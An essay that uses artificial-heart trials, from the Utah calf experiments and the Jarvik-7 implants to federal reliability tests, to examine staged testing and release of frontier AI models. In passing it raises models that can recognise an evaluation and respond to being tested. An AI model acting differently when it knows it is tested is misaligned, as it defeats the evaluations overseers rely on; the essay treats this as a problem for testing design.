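# Artificial heart trials as a model for the staged release of frontier AI

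## How heart implants and AI models are tested in stages

A total artificial heart is a pump that replaces the ventricles, the two lower chambers of the heart, which send blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. Surgeons cut the ventricles away to fit it, so the patient's life then depends on the machine. An assist device leaves the heart in place and helps it pump. Doctors use either device when drugs can no longer support a failing heart. If the device only has to keep the patient alive until a donor heart arrives, they call it a bridge to transplant.

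Engineers have long tested artificial hearts in stages. Before a surgeon permanently implanted a total artificial heart in a person in 1982, versions of it had kept calves and a bull alive for up to 268 days. Companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest existing capability, now follow a superficially similar sequence. They test a new model, let their own staff use it, give it to a few outsiders and then offer it to everyone. How much AI developers can learn from the heart trials depends on why staged testing works for hearts.

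### Bench, animals, people

A committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, set out the usual order of tests in *Total Artificial Hearts* (1991). Engineers first run the pump in a laboratory rig that imitates the body and look for faults in design and manufacture. Surgeons then implant it in animals to learn how the pump and a living body affect each other. The committee considered animal trials particularly necessary for deciding whether to test the pump in people at all. Trials in patients come last and show whether the device helps them.

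Each stage can reveal things that the previous one could not. In one bench test, 12 Novacor assist devices ran unattended for two years with good results. But the rig pumped salt water instead of blood, used mechanical valves instead of tissue valves, and left out the implantable power source. The committee took the result as evidence that these pumps seldom break, but declined to use it to predict how patients would fare.

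Patient data support that caution. Among 186 people who received a temporary total artificial heart, about 1 percent had any mechanical failure, but 28 percent bled and needed another operation, 21 percent had infections, 19 percent had kidney failure and 13 percent had trouble with blood clots. Some of these complications came from the patients' existing illness. Bench tests could not have produced these figures, because they use salt water, which does not clot, and a laboratory rig without kidneys.

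In the United States, moving from animal tests to human trials requires an investigational device exemption, which is permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to try an unapproved device in people. According to FDA's *IDE Application*, the applicant must show reason to believe that the benefits to the subjects and the value of the knowledge gained outweigh the risks. Under FDA's *IDE Approval Process*, each patient must sign a consent form, only qualified investigators may receive the device, and the maker may not market it. The trial may begin if FDA does not object within 30 days and an ethics board at every participating hospital approves it.

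The permission limits the number of patients and hospitals. An early feasibility study enrols a small number of people and lets the designers alter the device as they learn from it. A pivotal study, which supplies the main evidence for an application to sell the device, is usually much larger, and FDA can approve that in stages too. In its guidance on these decisions, FDA (2014) gives the example of a 300-person study in which the agency wants to see a week of safety data on the first 30 people. FDA might first approve 50, so that doctors can keep enrolling patients while reviewers read the data, and then allow more if the data look acceptable.

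### The phases of a drug trial

Drug developers follow a similar series, and FDA's *Step 3* gives typical figures for it.

| Stage | People | Length | What researchers want to learn | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How much the body tolerates, and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, and how to design Phase 3 | About 33% |
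| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps, and its rarer or slower side effects | About 25–30% |
| Phase 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | How safe the drug proves once on sale | |

Multiplying the shares shows that of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 23 reach Phase 3 and six or seven get past it. Between each phase and the next is a gate, a decision point at which specified evidence must exist before the next stage begins.

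Each stage includes more people because small trials can miss rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously injures one person in 1,000. A trial with 100 people has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such injury, while a trial with 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance. The length of a trial also matters, because an injury that takes a year to develop won't appear in a three-month trial, however many volunteers take part.

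Even 3,000 people are few compared with the number who will eventually use a common drug, so monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. The FDA lists this monitoring as the last of five steps for both drugs and devices, after discovery, laboratory and animal research, research in people, and review. Regulators can respond to what they find by changing a product's label or taking it off the market, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?*, a paper on whether this kind of approval would suit AI.

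### When to widen exposure

At each of these stages, exposure should increase only if the previous stage has made serious harm unlikely enough. Exposure means the number of people, uses and permissions within the system's reach at that stage.

How unlikely serious harm must be before a trial moves on depends on the size of the next stage. If *n* people go through a stage and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range. After 30 unharmed patients, the rate could therefore still be near 10 percent. At that rate, there would be about 27 serious injuries among the remaining 270 patients in FDA's example, and about 1,000 among 10,000 patients. Good results from a small group justify moving to a somewhat larger group, but they give much less support for going straight to the whole population.

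How much risk is acceptable also depends on the patients' alternatives. Twenty-seven serious injuries might be tolerable among people who would otherwise die within weeks, but plainly intolerable among people with a mild complaint. When patients have no other treatment, FDA may allow limited enrolment even if nobody has yet been able to show a likely benefit through tests outside the human body.

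### From training to general release

Developers first train a frontier model on enormous amounts of text, images and audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between refining and testing until the model meets their specifications, and the stages of development often overlap.

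Evaluation begins before training ends. Developers test the abilities and behavior of snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training. They also test versions without safeguards, because these show the model's underlying abilities more clearly. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes this practice in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a published account of the model's tests. Outside evaluators also examined versions of the model before its launch.

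The next stage is internal use, in which the developer's own staff use the model for real work before any outside release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model.

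Some developers now assess a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving staff wide access, its first such review for any model, because it wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI assesses the model's behaviour before internal use may begin.

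In a limited release, a developer gives selected users access to a model before offering it to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work and did not plan to offer it generally. The stage can be brief for other models. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

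General release need not give every user the same permissions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards and reserves direct access to Mythos for vetted users. Other developers publish the weights themselves for anyone to download. The developer of GLM-5.3 did so only after vetted security partners had evaluated the model and a wider group had gained access online (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). After release, developers continue to gather feedback, adjust the model and connect it to new sources of information.

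At most of these points, the developer itself decides whether to continue. For example, *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026 and delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened its safeguards. Laws in California and New York require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans.

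### Six conditions for learning from a stage

The two sequences match loosely. Evaluations of a model correspond to bench and animal tests, internal use and limited release to the first trials in people, and general release to the sale of an approved product. Staged testing works in medicine because doctors can learn from a small group what a larger group would experience, and because few people are harmed if things go badly. Both advantages depend on facts about pumps, drugs and trials that roughly hold. If the same facts hold for frontier models, a model that has come through evaluation, internal use and limited release without serious harm is a reasonable candidate for wider release. If any of them does not hold, developers will learn less from the stages or protect fewer people by following them.

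Six such conditions matter.

1. The tested thing stays the same. A good result for one pump is weak evidence about a pump with a different valve. A sponsor who wants to change a device's design during a trial generally has to ask FDA first, and the agency advises against a staged pivotal study if the early data are likely to force design changes that would muddle the results. The strictest version of this rule is a design freeze, under which any change restarts the test.

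2. The stand-in resembles the real case. A stand-in is whatever researchers test in place of the real thing: a calf for a patient, salt water for blood, a simulated workplace for a real one. It has to resemble the original in the respects that cause harm. The Novacor rig was a fair stand-in for wear on the pump and a useless one for clotting.

3. The tested thing does not respond to being tested. A pump runs the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. The people in a trial are another matter, since patients who expect to improve may report that they have, and doctors may judge them more kindly. Researchers deal with this by using control groups and by concealing who received which treatment. They have never needed to conceal anything from the pump.

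4. Harm stays with those enrolled. If an artificial heart fails, the person who carries it may die, and that person signed a consent form that described the risk. The patient in the next bed is in no danger. Some biological medicines are a partial exception because they can carry infections, a risk that Carpenter and Ezell mention, though specialists know many of the warning signs.

5. The test lasts long enough to show slow failures. By 1991 doctors had used heart pumps temporarily more than 1,300 times, and the *Total Artificial Hearts* committee still found little information about how the devices would perform over years. Valves wear, and batteries lose capacity with repeated charging. One remedy is a duration threshold, a length of failure-free operation, fixed in advance, that a system must reach to pass a gate.

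6. Someone can stop or reverse the next stage. FDA can impose a clinical hold, after which a trial may enrol nobody new while the people already in it continue to receive care. In 1990 it withdrew the exemption for the Jarvik heart, until then in use as a temporary support, over doubts about the manufacturer's production and quality control. Such powers chiefly protect the next patient, because a surgeon cannot simply take an artificial heart back out.

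Medicine meets these conditions only approximately, and how far they hold for frontier models must be judged case by case. The heart trials bear on how closely an animal can stand in for a patient and how long a fixed design must run before the result counts. The drug TGN1412 harmed volunteers after animal tests had failed to predict the harm. For AI, the most useful cases involve limited releases, medical software that changes after approval, models that can recognise an evaluation, and harm that a model can do before any release.

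## The Utah animal experiments and the first permanent implant

In 1957 Willem Kolff, a Dutch-born inventor of artificial organs, replaced a dog's heart with a mechanical one at the Cleveland Clinic, and the dog lived for 90 minutes. Kolff moved to the University of Utah in 1967, and his group there spent about 15 years putting artificial hearts into calves. In December 1982 Utah surgeons implanted one of the group's designs, the Jarvik-7, in a dying man. It was the first artificial heart implanted in a person with the intention of leaving it there, though many accounts wrongly call it the first implanted in a person at all. Surgeons in Houston had already used two, but only to keep patients alive until a transplant.

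The Jarvik-7, like the models before it, consisted of two plastic chambers, one for each ventricle. A flexible diaphragm divided each chamber, with blood on one side and air on the other. A bedside machine sent pulses of compressed air through tubes that passed through the skin, and each pulse pushed the diaphragm, which forced the blood into the arteries. Valves stopped the blood from flowing back. The diaphragm had to flex about 40 million times a year and could fail, blood could clot on the artificial surfaces, and germs could follow the air tubes into the chest.

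### Records and typical survival

*Development of Total Artificial Heart* (Fukumasu, 1980) describes the Utah experiments from inside the group. Its dates and devices sometimes differ from those in popular histories. The table follows Fukumasu for the animals up to 1977.

| Animal | Year | Survival | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1957 | 90 minutes | Early Kolff design |
| Tony, a calf | 1973–74 | 30 days | Jarvik-3 with a rough fabric lining |
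| Burk, a young bull | 1974 | 95 days | Jarvik-3 with a smooth polyurethane lining |
| Abebe, a calf | 1977 | About six months | Jarvik-5 |
| Unnamed calf | Reported in 1981 | 221 days | Jarvik-7 type |
| Alfred Lord Tennyson, a calf | 1981 | 268 days | Probably a Jarvik-5 |

Popular histories usually report survival times of 90 days for Burk in 1975 and 184 days for Abebe in 1976. Fukumasu lists Burk as the only calf of 1974 to survive more than three months, so Burk must be the paper's 95-day survivor.

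It is less clear which model of heart Tennyson had. *Plastic and Permanent* (Latson, 2014) credits the 268-day record to one of Jarvik's hearts without saying which, while other accounts name the Jarvik-5. But a consent form for later Jarvik-7 patients, included in the congressional hearing record *Status of the Artificial Heart Program* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1986), cites an animal that survived 260 days, as if the record belonged to their model. If Tennyson did have a Jarvik-5, the record was set with an older model than the one implanted in people, and the longest documented run of a Jarvik-7 type was 221 days.

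No rule required a calf to live for 90 or 184 days before a surgeon could operate on a person. Researchers had an early goal of keeping an animal alive for 100 hours, which no laboratory managed until 1970. In those years, according to Fukumasu, they commonly measured success by the longest survival, so each new figure was the best result so far. John Norris, then FDA's deputy commissioner, told the House Committee on Science and Technology what the agency had reviewed before it allowed the human trial, and he mentioned no minimum number of days. Numerical thresholds came later, with the federal reliability tests.

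A record survival time is a poor guide to the next case, so a patient would want to know how long the animals usually survived. A laboratory that operates on more calves will tend to beat its own record even if its pumps get no better, because it has more chances of an exceptionally lucky animal. An AI developer who reports only the best of many attempts gives a similarly flattering picture.

Fukumasu reports on 20 calves that received artificial hearts in about a year from June 1977. Five died within two weeks. The other 15 lived for more than a month, which gave the research group the 75 percent survival rate it had been aiming for and had never reached before 1977. Only nine had lived for more than two months, and only four for more than three. Average survival was 63 days, with three calves still alive, and the longest was 184 days.

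Most of the early deaths had little to do with the pump. Ventilators set at too high a pressure damaged the lungs of two calves. A third received mismatched blood, and a fourth got a tenth of the intended dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The fifth had been born with a hole in its heart and bled to death after the surgeons tried to repair it. The survival rate therefore depended on the team's skill as well as the quality of the device.

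The engineers learned more about the pump from the later deaths. Diaphragms kept breaking until September 1977, when the group began building them with four layers instead of three. After that, the most common cause of death was an overgrowth of fibrous tissue, which narrowed the passages where blood entered and left the pump. The 75 percent figure therefore mixes two versions of the Jarvik-5, and the patients later received a different model. Under a design freeze, the count would have restarted after each change.

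### Calves that outgrew their hearts

Calves are also imperfect stand-ins for human patients because they keep growing. The Utah calves weighed 86 kg on average at surgery. One of them, Sirius, grew from 75 kg to 178 kg in six months, then died of paralysis after slipping on a rubber mat. Fukumasu estimated that a calf weighing more than 180 kg needs over 16 litres of blood a minute, but the Jarvik-5 could pump at most 13.6 litres a minute in bench tests. One of the 20 calves died because it outgrew its artificial heart.

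The calf that lived for 221 days also seemed to be outgrowing its pump. *A seven-month survival of a calf with an artificial heart* (Mochizuki, Lawson and colleagues, 1981) reported that it grew to 171 kg and showed the typical signs of too little blood flow before it died. But at autopsy the researchers found a bigger problem than the calf's growth. Tissue had spread around the valve where blood entered the left side of the pump and had partly blocked it. They had already suspected a blockage from changes in the air pressure that drove the heart. The cause of death, however, was intestinal bleeding.

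The calves' growth made long tests difficult to run and interpret. Adult patients do not double in weight, so a failure caused by growth provided almost no evidence of how the pump would perform in a person. But growth also meant that few calves could have carried the heart for the years a patient would hope for. Fukumasu thought that two years of reliable service might not be enough for human use and that five might be necessary. No calf came near two years. Jarvik told the House Committee on Science and Technology that the Jarvik-7's diaphragm routinely lasted four to five years in a laboratory rig, but a rig could not test whether tissue would grow over a valve.

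Fukumasu also listed ways people differ from calves. People stand upright or lie on their backs, which changes how blood returns to the heart, and they may find the noise of the machine and the loss of movement hard to bear. The group had tested the fit of its artificial heart in human cadavers as early as 1976, but it could not learn from calves or cadavers what living with the device would be like for a person.

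### Permission for seven patients

In 1981 the Utah group asked the FDA for an investigational device exemption. Norris dated the approval to the same year, but *A Change of Heart* (Dark, 2022), a University of Utah history, describes seven months of negotiations that ran into 1982. According to Jarvik, the protocol took more than two years to write and approve.

The FDA first reviewed the bench and animal data to learn whether the materials were toxic, whether the pump damaged blood cells, and whether its valves and other parts would keep working for a long time inside a body. It then examined the plan for the human trial. The research goals had to be achievable, the surgeons and engineers had to be qualified, and the hospital had to commit to long-term care. Only people with no other treatment left could take part. They and their families had to understand that the patient would be attached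 to a large machine and might suffer a stroke or kidney damage.

The exemption allowed one surgeon, William DeVries, to perform seven implants. Norris explained the number as a compromise. The operation was new and dangerous enough to justify a tighter limit than usual, but DeVries needed enough patients to notice trends and adjust his approach. Norris likened the study to a Phase 1 drug trial.

In a group of seven recipients, at least one would almost certainly have a complication that affects half of all recipients. If the complication affected only one in 20, there would be about a 70 percent chance that none of the seven had it.

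In University of Utah Health's *The First Artificial Heart, 30 Years Later*, DeVries recalls that the university's review board counted the implant as a success if the patient came out of surgery alive. This low standard shocked DeVries, who hoped the patient would live somewhat longer and with some quality of life. A later patient who died after ten days would have counted as a success under the board's definition.

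According to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart*, a federal advisory group had wanted several broader ethical questions settled before human tests began. These included how to obtain consent, how heavy publicity might affect a patient's decisions, and what kind of life a recipient could expect.

### Barney Clark's 112 days

Barney Clark was a 61-year-old dentist from Seattle with a failing heart muscle. DeVries invited him to watch a Jarvik-7 operation on a cow, and Clark saw the animal wake up and walk around. He turned down the implant, pointing out that the cow, unlike him, had been healthy before the operation. He changed his mind at Thanksgiving, when he was so ill that his son had to carry him to the table.

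Clark's objection was a good one. The Utah group watched its calves for two or three weeks before surgery, tested their lungs and rejected those with fevers. But the human trial admitted only people close to death. Clark had chronic lung disease as well as heart failure, and on the night of the operation his heart was pumping about a litre of blood a minute, a fifth of the normal rate.

DeVries and his colleagues implanted the heart on 2 December 1982, in an operation that took about seven hours. *Clinical use of the total artificial heart* (1984), the medical report on the case, gives the blood flow afterwards as around seven litres a minute. About a week later Clark had seizures, which his doctors blamed on an imbalance of fluids and salts, and he was often confused from then on.

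On day 13 a valve in the left side of Clark's pump broke, and the surgeons had to replace that whole side. There had been some warning in the calf experiments. The only calf in Fukumasu's series with mechanical outlet valves needed a second operation on the day of its implant because one of the valves had failed. After Clark's operation, FDA let the manufacturer use a different type of valve in later hearts. This was sensible, but it meant the second patient would receive a slightly different device from the first.

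The rest of Clark's troubles were mostly medical. His lungs and kidneys failed repeatedly, and the drugs that kept his blood from clotting made him bleed. On day 92 he developed diarrhoea and vomiting. He inhaled some of the vomit, then got pneumonia and blood poisoning, and he died on day 112. The autopsy showed severe inflammation of the bowel, and DeVries later thought the team had probably caused it by giving Clark too many antibiotics. The artificial heart was intact, with no clots or infection in it, and was still pumping when DeVries and Clark's wife agreed to switch it off.

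As a test of the pump, the result was encouraging apart from the valve, but Clark spent 16 weeks in hospital, many of them miserable. *Clinical use of the total artificial heart* recommends further trials while describing the procedure as "still highly experimental".

### The four later recipients

Four more people received a permanent Jarvik-7. DeVries, who had moved to a hospital in Louisville, Kentucky, operated on three of them. Bjarne Semb operated on the other in Stockholm, outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

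| Recipient | Implant | Survival | Main complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barney Clark | December 1982 | 112 days | Broken valve, seizures, kidney failure, infection |
| William Schroeder | November 1984 | 620 days | Four strokes |
| Murray Haydon | February 1985 | 488 days | Bleeding, lasting lung trouble, one stroke |
| Leif Stenberg | April 1985 | 229 days | Infection, fatal stroke |
| Jack Burcham | April 1985 | 10 days | Bleeding, kidney failure |

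Schroeder did well until his first stroke, 19 days after the operation. He later lived for a time in an apartment near the hospital and visited his home town, though the strokes left him severely disabled. Haydon recovered from his stroke within days. His worst problem began when doctors removed a monitoring tube, which caused heavy bleeding and left him dependent on a ventilator for much of his remaining life. Stenberg had the best months of the five. He went out to restaurants with a portable driver and once climbed five flights of stairs to a birthday party. The artificial heart did not fit Burcham properly because his rib cage was deformed and the team had no smaller model available.

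By the summer of 1985, FDA was worried about the strokes, and that December it called a meeting of outside experts to decide whether the trial should go on. By then two of the four American patients had suffered five strokes between them. All four had developed acute kidney failure and needed a second operation. The experts voted unanimously to let the trial continue, on condition that FDA review the data from each implant before approving the next. DeVries had permission for three more implants but had done none of them by 1988, when he published his patients' medical histories.

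Jarvik thought the agency far too cautious. He argued before the House Committee on Science and Technology that these patients had been hours or days from death, and that the first people to receive human heart transplants had done worse. Only 11 of the first 50 transplant patients lived for more than six months, compared with three of the five who received his heart. His first point is strong, but the comparison with transplants is weaker than it looks, because with only five patients the true rate of six-month survival could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. That range includes the 22 percent for early transplants. Survival alone also doesn't fully describe what happened to Schroeder.

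### What the animals had and had not predicted

Norris said that FDA had known from the animal studies that strokes and kidney damage were possible, but was troubled by how severe they were and how regularly they occurred. Evidence of clotting dated back to at least 1975, when Oster, Olsen and colleagues, in *Survival for 18 Days With a Jarvik-Type Artificial Heart*, described a calf that looked healthy until its eighteenth day and then fell into a coma. They found large clots in both upper chambers of its heart, which surgeons leave in place when they implant the device.

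By 1978, though, clotting seemed to be largely under control. The Jarvik-5 had no sharp corner where the diaphragm met the wall, which removed one place for clots to form. Fukumasu reported almost no visible clotting on the pump's surface after as long as six months. Two calves had lived for more than five months without anti-clotting drugs. Fukumasu mentions that clots that broke loose in the 20 calves damaged the lungs and kidneys, but does not list strokes among the complications.

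Part of the explanation may be that a mild stroke would have been hard to detect in a calf. Michael Drummond, who received a Jarvik-7 as a bridge to transplant in 1985, had a small stroke on his seventh day. He stuttered and spoke slowly for a while, but brain scans showed no damage. A calf with the same injury would probably have seemed well. The Utah researchers examined an animal's brain under the microscope only if the animal had shown neurological symptoms while alive, so they would have missed such an injury at autopsy too.

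The patients' treatment may also have contributed. Doctors had to give them enough anti-clotting drugs to prevent strokes caused by clots, but not so much that the drugs caused strokes from bleeding. Schroeder had two strokes of each kind. The FDA's experts blamed both the device and the way doctors managed it, and Jack Copeland, Drummond's surgeon, thought closer monitoring could probably have prevented his patient's stroke. Norris admitted that no one yet knew whether strokes were inevitable with this heart. The calf experiments could not have settled the question, because some of the calves had got by without the drugs.

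In other respects the animals made the heart look worse than it was. Calcium deposits were a severe problem in calves, but Jarvik reported no sign of them in people. The tissue overgrowth that killed many of the later Utah calves is not among the causes of death of the five permanent recipients. These patients lived for 292 days on average, more than four times as long as the calves of 1977 and 1978. The comparison is rough, since the pumps had changed and three of the calves were still alive when Fukumasu counted. But forecasts based on the calves would have underestimated both how long patients would survive and their risk of stroke.

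Longer animal tests would probably not have helped with the strokes. Schroeder and Haydon both outlived every animal that had carried an artificial heart, so for many months their doctors had no animal experience to go on. But Schroeder's first stroke came on day 19, Haydon's after five months and Stenberg's fatal one by day 229, all within the 268 days that the calf Tennyson had lived. The tests missed the strokes because healthy calves differed from sick patients in ways that affected the risk of stroke. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by lengthening a simulated test that leaves out the cause of the harm.

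### Implants outside the sequence

Denton Cooley, a surgeon at the Texas Heart Institute in Houston, had put a total artificial heart into a patient in April 1969, 13 years before Clark's operation. Even *Robert Jarvik, MD on the Jarvik-7*, a page on the website of Jarvik's company, Jarvik Heart, credits Cooley with the first temporary implant. Cooley's patient could not recover from heart surgery, and the device kept him alive while the hospital appealed for a donor. It ran for 64 hours, until the man received a human heart. He died of a lung infection 32 hours later.

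Cooley had very little animal evidence to rely on. No laboratory had yet kept an animal alive on an artificial heart for even 100 hours. But he broke no federal rule on testing, because none existed. Until Congress changed the law in 1976, FDA could act against a medical device only after it had gone on sale and proved unsafe.

By 1981, when Cooley made his second attempt, the law did require an exemption. FDA had granted exemptions for a total artificial heart to other surgeons, but not to him. His patient had suffered a heart attack during a bypass operation. According to the Institute of Medicine, the device supported the patient for 54 hours, until a donor heart became available.

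The third case led FDA to write new rules. In March 1985, a newly transplanted heart stopped for good in one of Copeland's patients at the University of Arizona in Tucson. The man spent two and a half hours on a heart-lung machine while staff called every organ centre in the western United States. Copeland then remembered that a colleague in Phoenix was working on an artificial heart. Kevin Cheng, a dentist, had designed it for calves, and one was ready for an operation on a calf the next day. The Phoenix heart had been implanted in only four animals, and the longest survivor had lived for little more than 12 hours. Copeland had done no laboratory work with artificial hearts. The device was too large for the man's chest, so the surgeons left the chest open and covered it with sterile wrapping.

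The Phoenix heart kept the patient's blood pressure up for 11 or 12 hours, and his kidney and brain function improved. The surgeons then gave him a second donor heart, and he died about a day and a half later of pneumonia and blood poisoning.

Copeland insisted that the device had done the man no harm, and nothing in his account suggests otherwise. But the missing tests may have harmed the patient indirectly. The team went ahead with the second transplant so quickly because nobody knew how long the Phoenix heart would last. Copeland's one regret was not leaving it in for much longer, which might have given his patient time to recover and his doctors time to treat the infection. With results from a few dozen calves, he would have known whether it was safe to wait.

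Partly because of this case, FDA issued guidance that allowed a doctor to use an unapproved device once in an emergency to save a life. The doctor had to try to obtain consent and an independent medical opinion, notify FDA immediately after the operation, and be able to justify the decision afterwards. The manufacturer could not then ship any more devices until FDA had approved a proper trial. Norris said the agency wanted to stop hospitals from stockpiling untested hearts and avoiding the normal process.

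The rule soon became difficult to maintain. A surgeon in Minneapolis implanted a new, smaller version of the Jarvik-7 in a woman named Mary Lund as a one-time emergency. In February 1986 Copeland asked to use the same model in another dying patient, Bernadette Chayrez, and FDA agreed. Jarvik observed that the agency had approved every request a surgeon made for a particular patient, whatever its written policy. By April, according to Copeland, FDA had agreed to accept the experience with these two women in place of further animal experiments on the smaller heart if the team submitted the data.

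## The federal reliability tests and the AbioCor heart

The Utah surgeons had no minimum time that a calf had to survive before they could operate on a person. By the late 1980s the federal government had begun to set such minimums. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the National Institutes of Health, had funded artificial heart research since 1964 and now wanted evidence that a pump would keep running before patients depended on it permanently.

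The first figure was the goal for a test of the Novacor assist device, in which 12 pumps ran for two years in salt water. *In vitro and in vivo testing of a totally implantable left ventricular assist system* (Jassawalla, Daniel and colleagues, 1988) gives the goal as 80 percent reliability over two years, at 60 percent confidence. The engineers had to show, with moderate certainty, that at least four in five pumps would last two years.

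Total artificial hearts took longer to reach that point. According to MIT Technology Review's *CPR for the Artificial Heart*, Congress required NHLBI in January 1988 to award $22.6 million to four groups designing fully implantable hearts. Officials thought the technology inadequate and cancelled the contracts a few months later, but all four groups were under contract again by 1990. After 1996, only Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) and Abiomed, a Massachusetts company, remained. An expert panel that reviewed the programme for NHLBI (1999) reported that each had to run eight hearts in a laboratory rig for two years without failure, and hearts in calves for a total of 24 animal-months without failure. The design goal was five years.

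### What eight pumps can show

Suppose every pump has the same chance, *R*, of lasting two years. The chance that *n* pumps all last is then *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. If *R* is low, a perfect result would take a lot of luck. Statisticians therefore pick a confidence level, *C*, and look for the value of *R* at which a perfect result would happen only 1 − *C* of the time. That value is the lower bound on reliability:

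*R* = (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*)

For eight pumps and 60 percent confidence, the bound is 0.4^(1/8), or about 89 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the level most medical researchers use, it drops to 69 percent. A heart that stopped in nearly one patient in three within two years would still have a 5 percent chance of passing the test.

| Pumps tested, none failing | Reliability shown at 60% confidence | Reliability shown at 95% confidence | Rule-of-three estimate at 95% |
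|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 55% | 40% |
| 8 | 89% | 69% | 63% |
| 12 | 93% | 78% | 75% |
| 30 | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| 60 | 98% | 95% | 95% |

The last column applies the 3/*n* limit used earlier for unharmed patients, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The rule sets the limit too high for eight pumps but works well for about 30 or more. It also shows how many trials are needed to rule out rare failures. To show that an AI model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 tasks without an incident, and those tasks would have to resemble the model's real work.

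Sixty percent confidence is a low standard, but one reason to accept it was that each pump was expensive and occupied a test rig for two years. Another was that a rule allowing no failures can reject good designs. A heart with a true reliability of 95 percent would have only a 66 percent chance of all eight pumps passing.

The calf threshold needs a different calculation because it adds up time from different animals. The usual method assumes that a pump's chance of failing in a given month doesn't depend on its age. If the pump's mean life is *m*, the chance of no failure in a total running time *T* is *e*^(−*T*/*m*), and the lower bound on the mean life at confidence level *C* is *T* divided by the natural logarithm of 1/(1 − *C*). Twenty-four animal-months without failure therefore show a mean life of at least 26 months at 60 percent confidence, but at least only eight months at 95 percent.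 Showing a mean life of at least five years at 95 percent confidence would take about 180 animal-months without failure.

These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Jassawalla and colleagues used it to report that their pumps had already shown 80 percent reliability over two years, at 80 percent confidence, after running for only 14 months on average. The arithmetic is correct, because 14.3 failure-free years in total imply a mean life of more than 8.8 years. But if a part wears out after 18 months, 14 months of testing will not reveal it, however many pumps are running. By the same method, eight hearts that ran for two years would show 75 percent reliability over five years at 60 percent confidence, although nobody would have observed a heart in its third year. Anyone who treats 1,000 one-hour tests of an AI agent as equal to one 1,000-hour test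 also assumes a constant failure rate.

### Why the tests started again in 1999

These calculations also assume that every pump is the same, so they hold only if the design is frozen. Penn State's history shows why a freeze was needed.

Between 1993 and 1996, the Penn State group implanted a developmental heart in 20 animals and supported them for 36 days on average. Problems with the device ended eight of these experiments, and the engineers changed the design or the way they built it after seven of them. They froze the design in November 1996 and implanted six hearts of that design over the next two years. Two malfunctioned on the day of surgery, and a third was pumping poorly when the team stopped the experiment on day 34. One did not fit properly, and one animal died of infection and organ failure after a week. Only the remaining one ran without trouble until the planned end of its experiment,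 at 88 days. Together the six hearts ran for a little over four months with several failures, short of the goal of 24 months with none.

The freeze meant that the poor results clearly belonged to a single design, though it did not improve the heart. Systems also failed in the bench tests, and by 1999 both groups had traced the failures to faults in design and manufacturing. An independent board approved their plans to fix these faults, and the groups prepared to build new hearts and restart the reliability tests that autumn. The repaired heart was a different product, so its two-year test had to start over. An AI developer who updated a model every few weeks could never finish a two-year test under such a rule.

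Freezing a design becomes harder once patients are involved, because a doctor who finds a dangerous fault will want it fixed before the next operation. *Long-term mechanical circulatory support system reliability recommendation* (Altieri, Berson and colleagues, 1998) therefore covered how to qualify design changes during a human trial, as well as how to test pumps beforehand. It also gave advice on what surgeons and prospective patients should learn about a pump's reliability. FDA and NHLBI staff helped write it, as did engineers such as Jassawalla, whose own device had gone through the tests.

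### Short tests and long tests

Abiomed carried out 57 animal studies between November 1993 and November 1998, 22 of them without the fully implanted system. NHLBI's panel grouped the results by how long each study lasted.

| Reason the study ended | Under 10 days | 11 to 108 days |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the animal | 26 | 6 |
| Problem in the device | 10 | 14 |
| Planned end | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 21 |

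Problems with the animal ended most of the short studies, and problems with the artificial heart ended most of the longer ones. Abiomed's researchers concluded that the animals' problems appear in the first three weeks and that survival after that depends more on the device. This makes sense, since the animal has to recover from major surgery first, and parts take time to wear or leak.

If Abiomed had stopped every study at ten days, it would have seen 10 device problems in 57 studies and might have thought surgery was its main difficulty. Running hundreds more ten-day studies would have measured the early problems more precisely without showing the later ones. Early deaths also hid faults, because a heart that would have broken on day 40 looks sound if the calf dies on day four. The figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate for the finished heart, though, because Abiomed kept changing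 the design in response to what it found.

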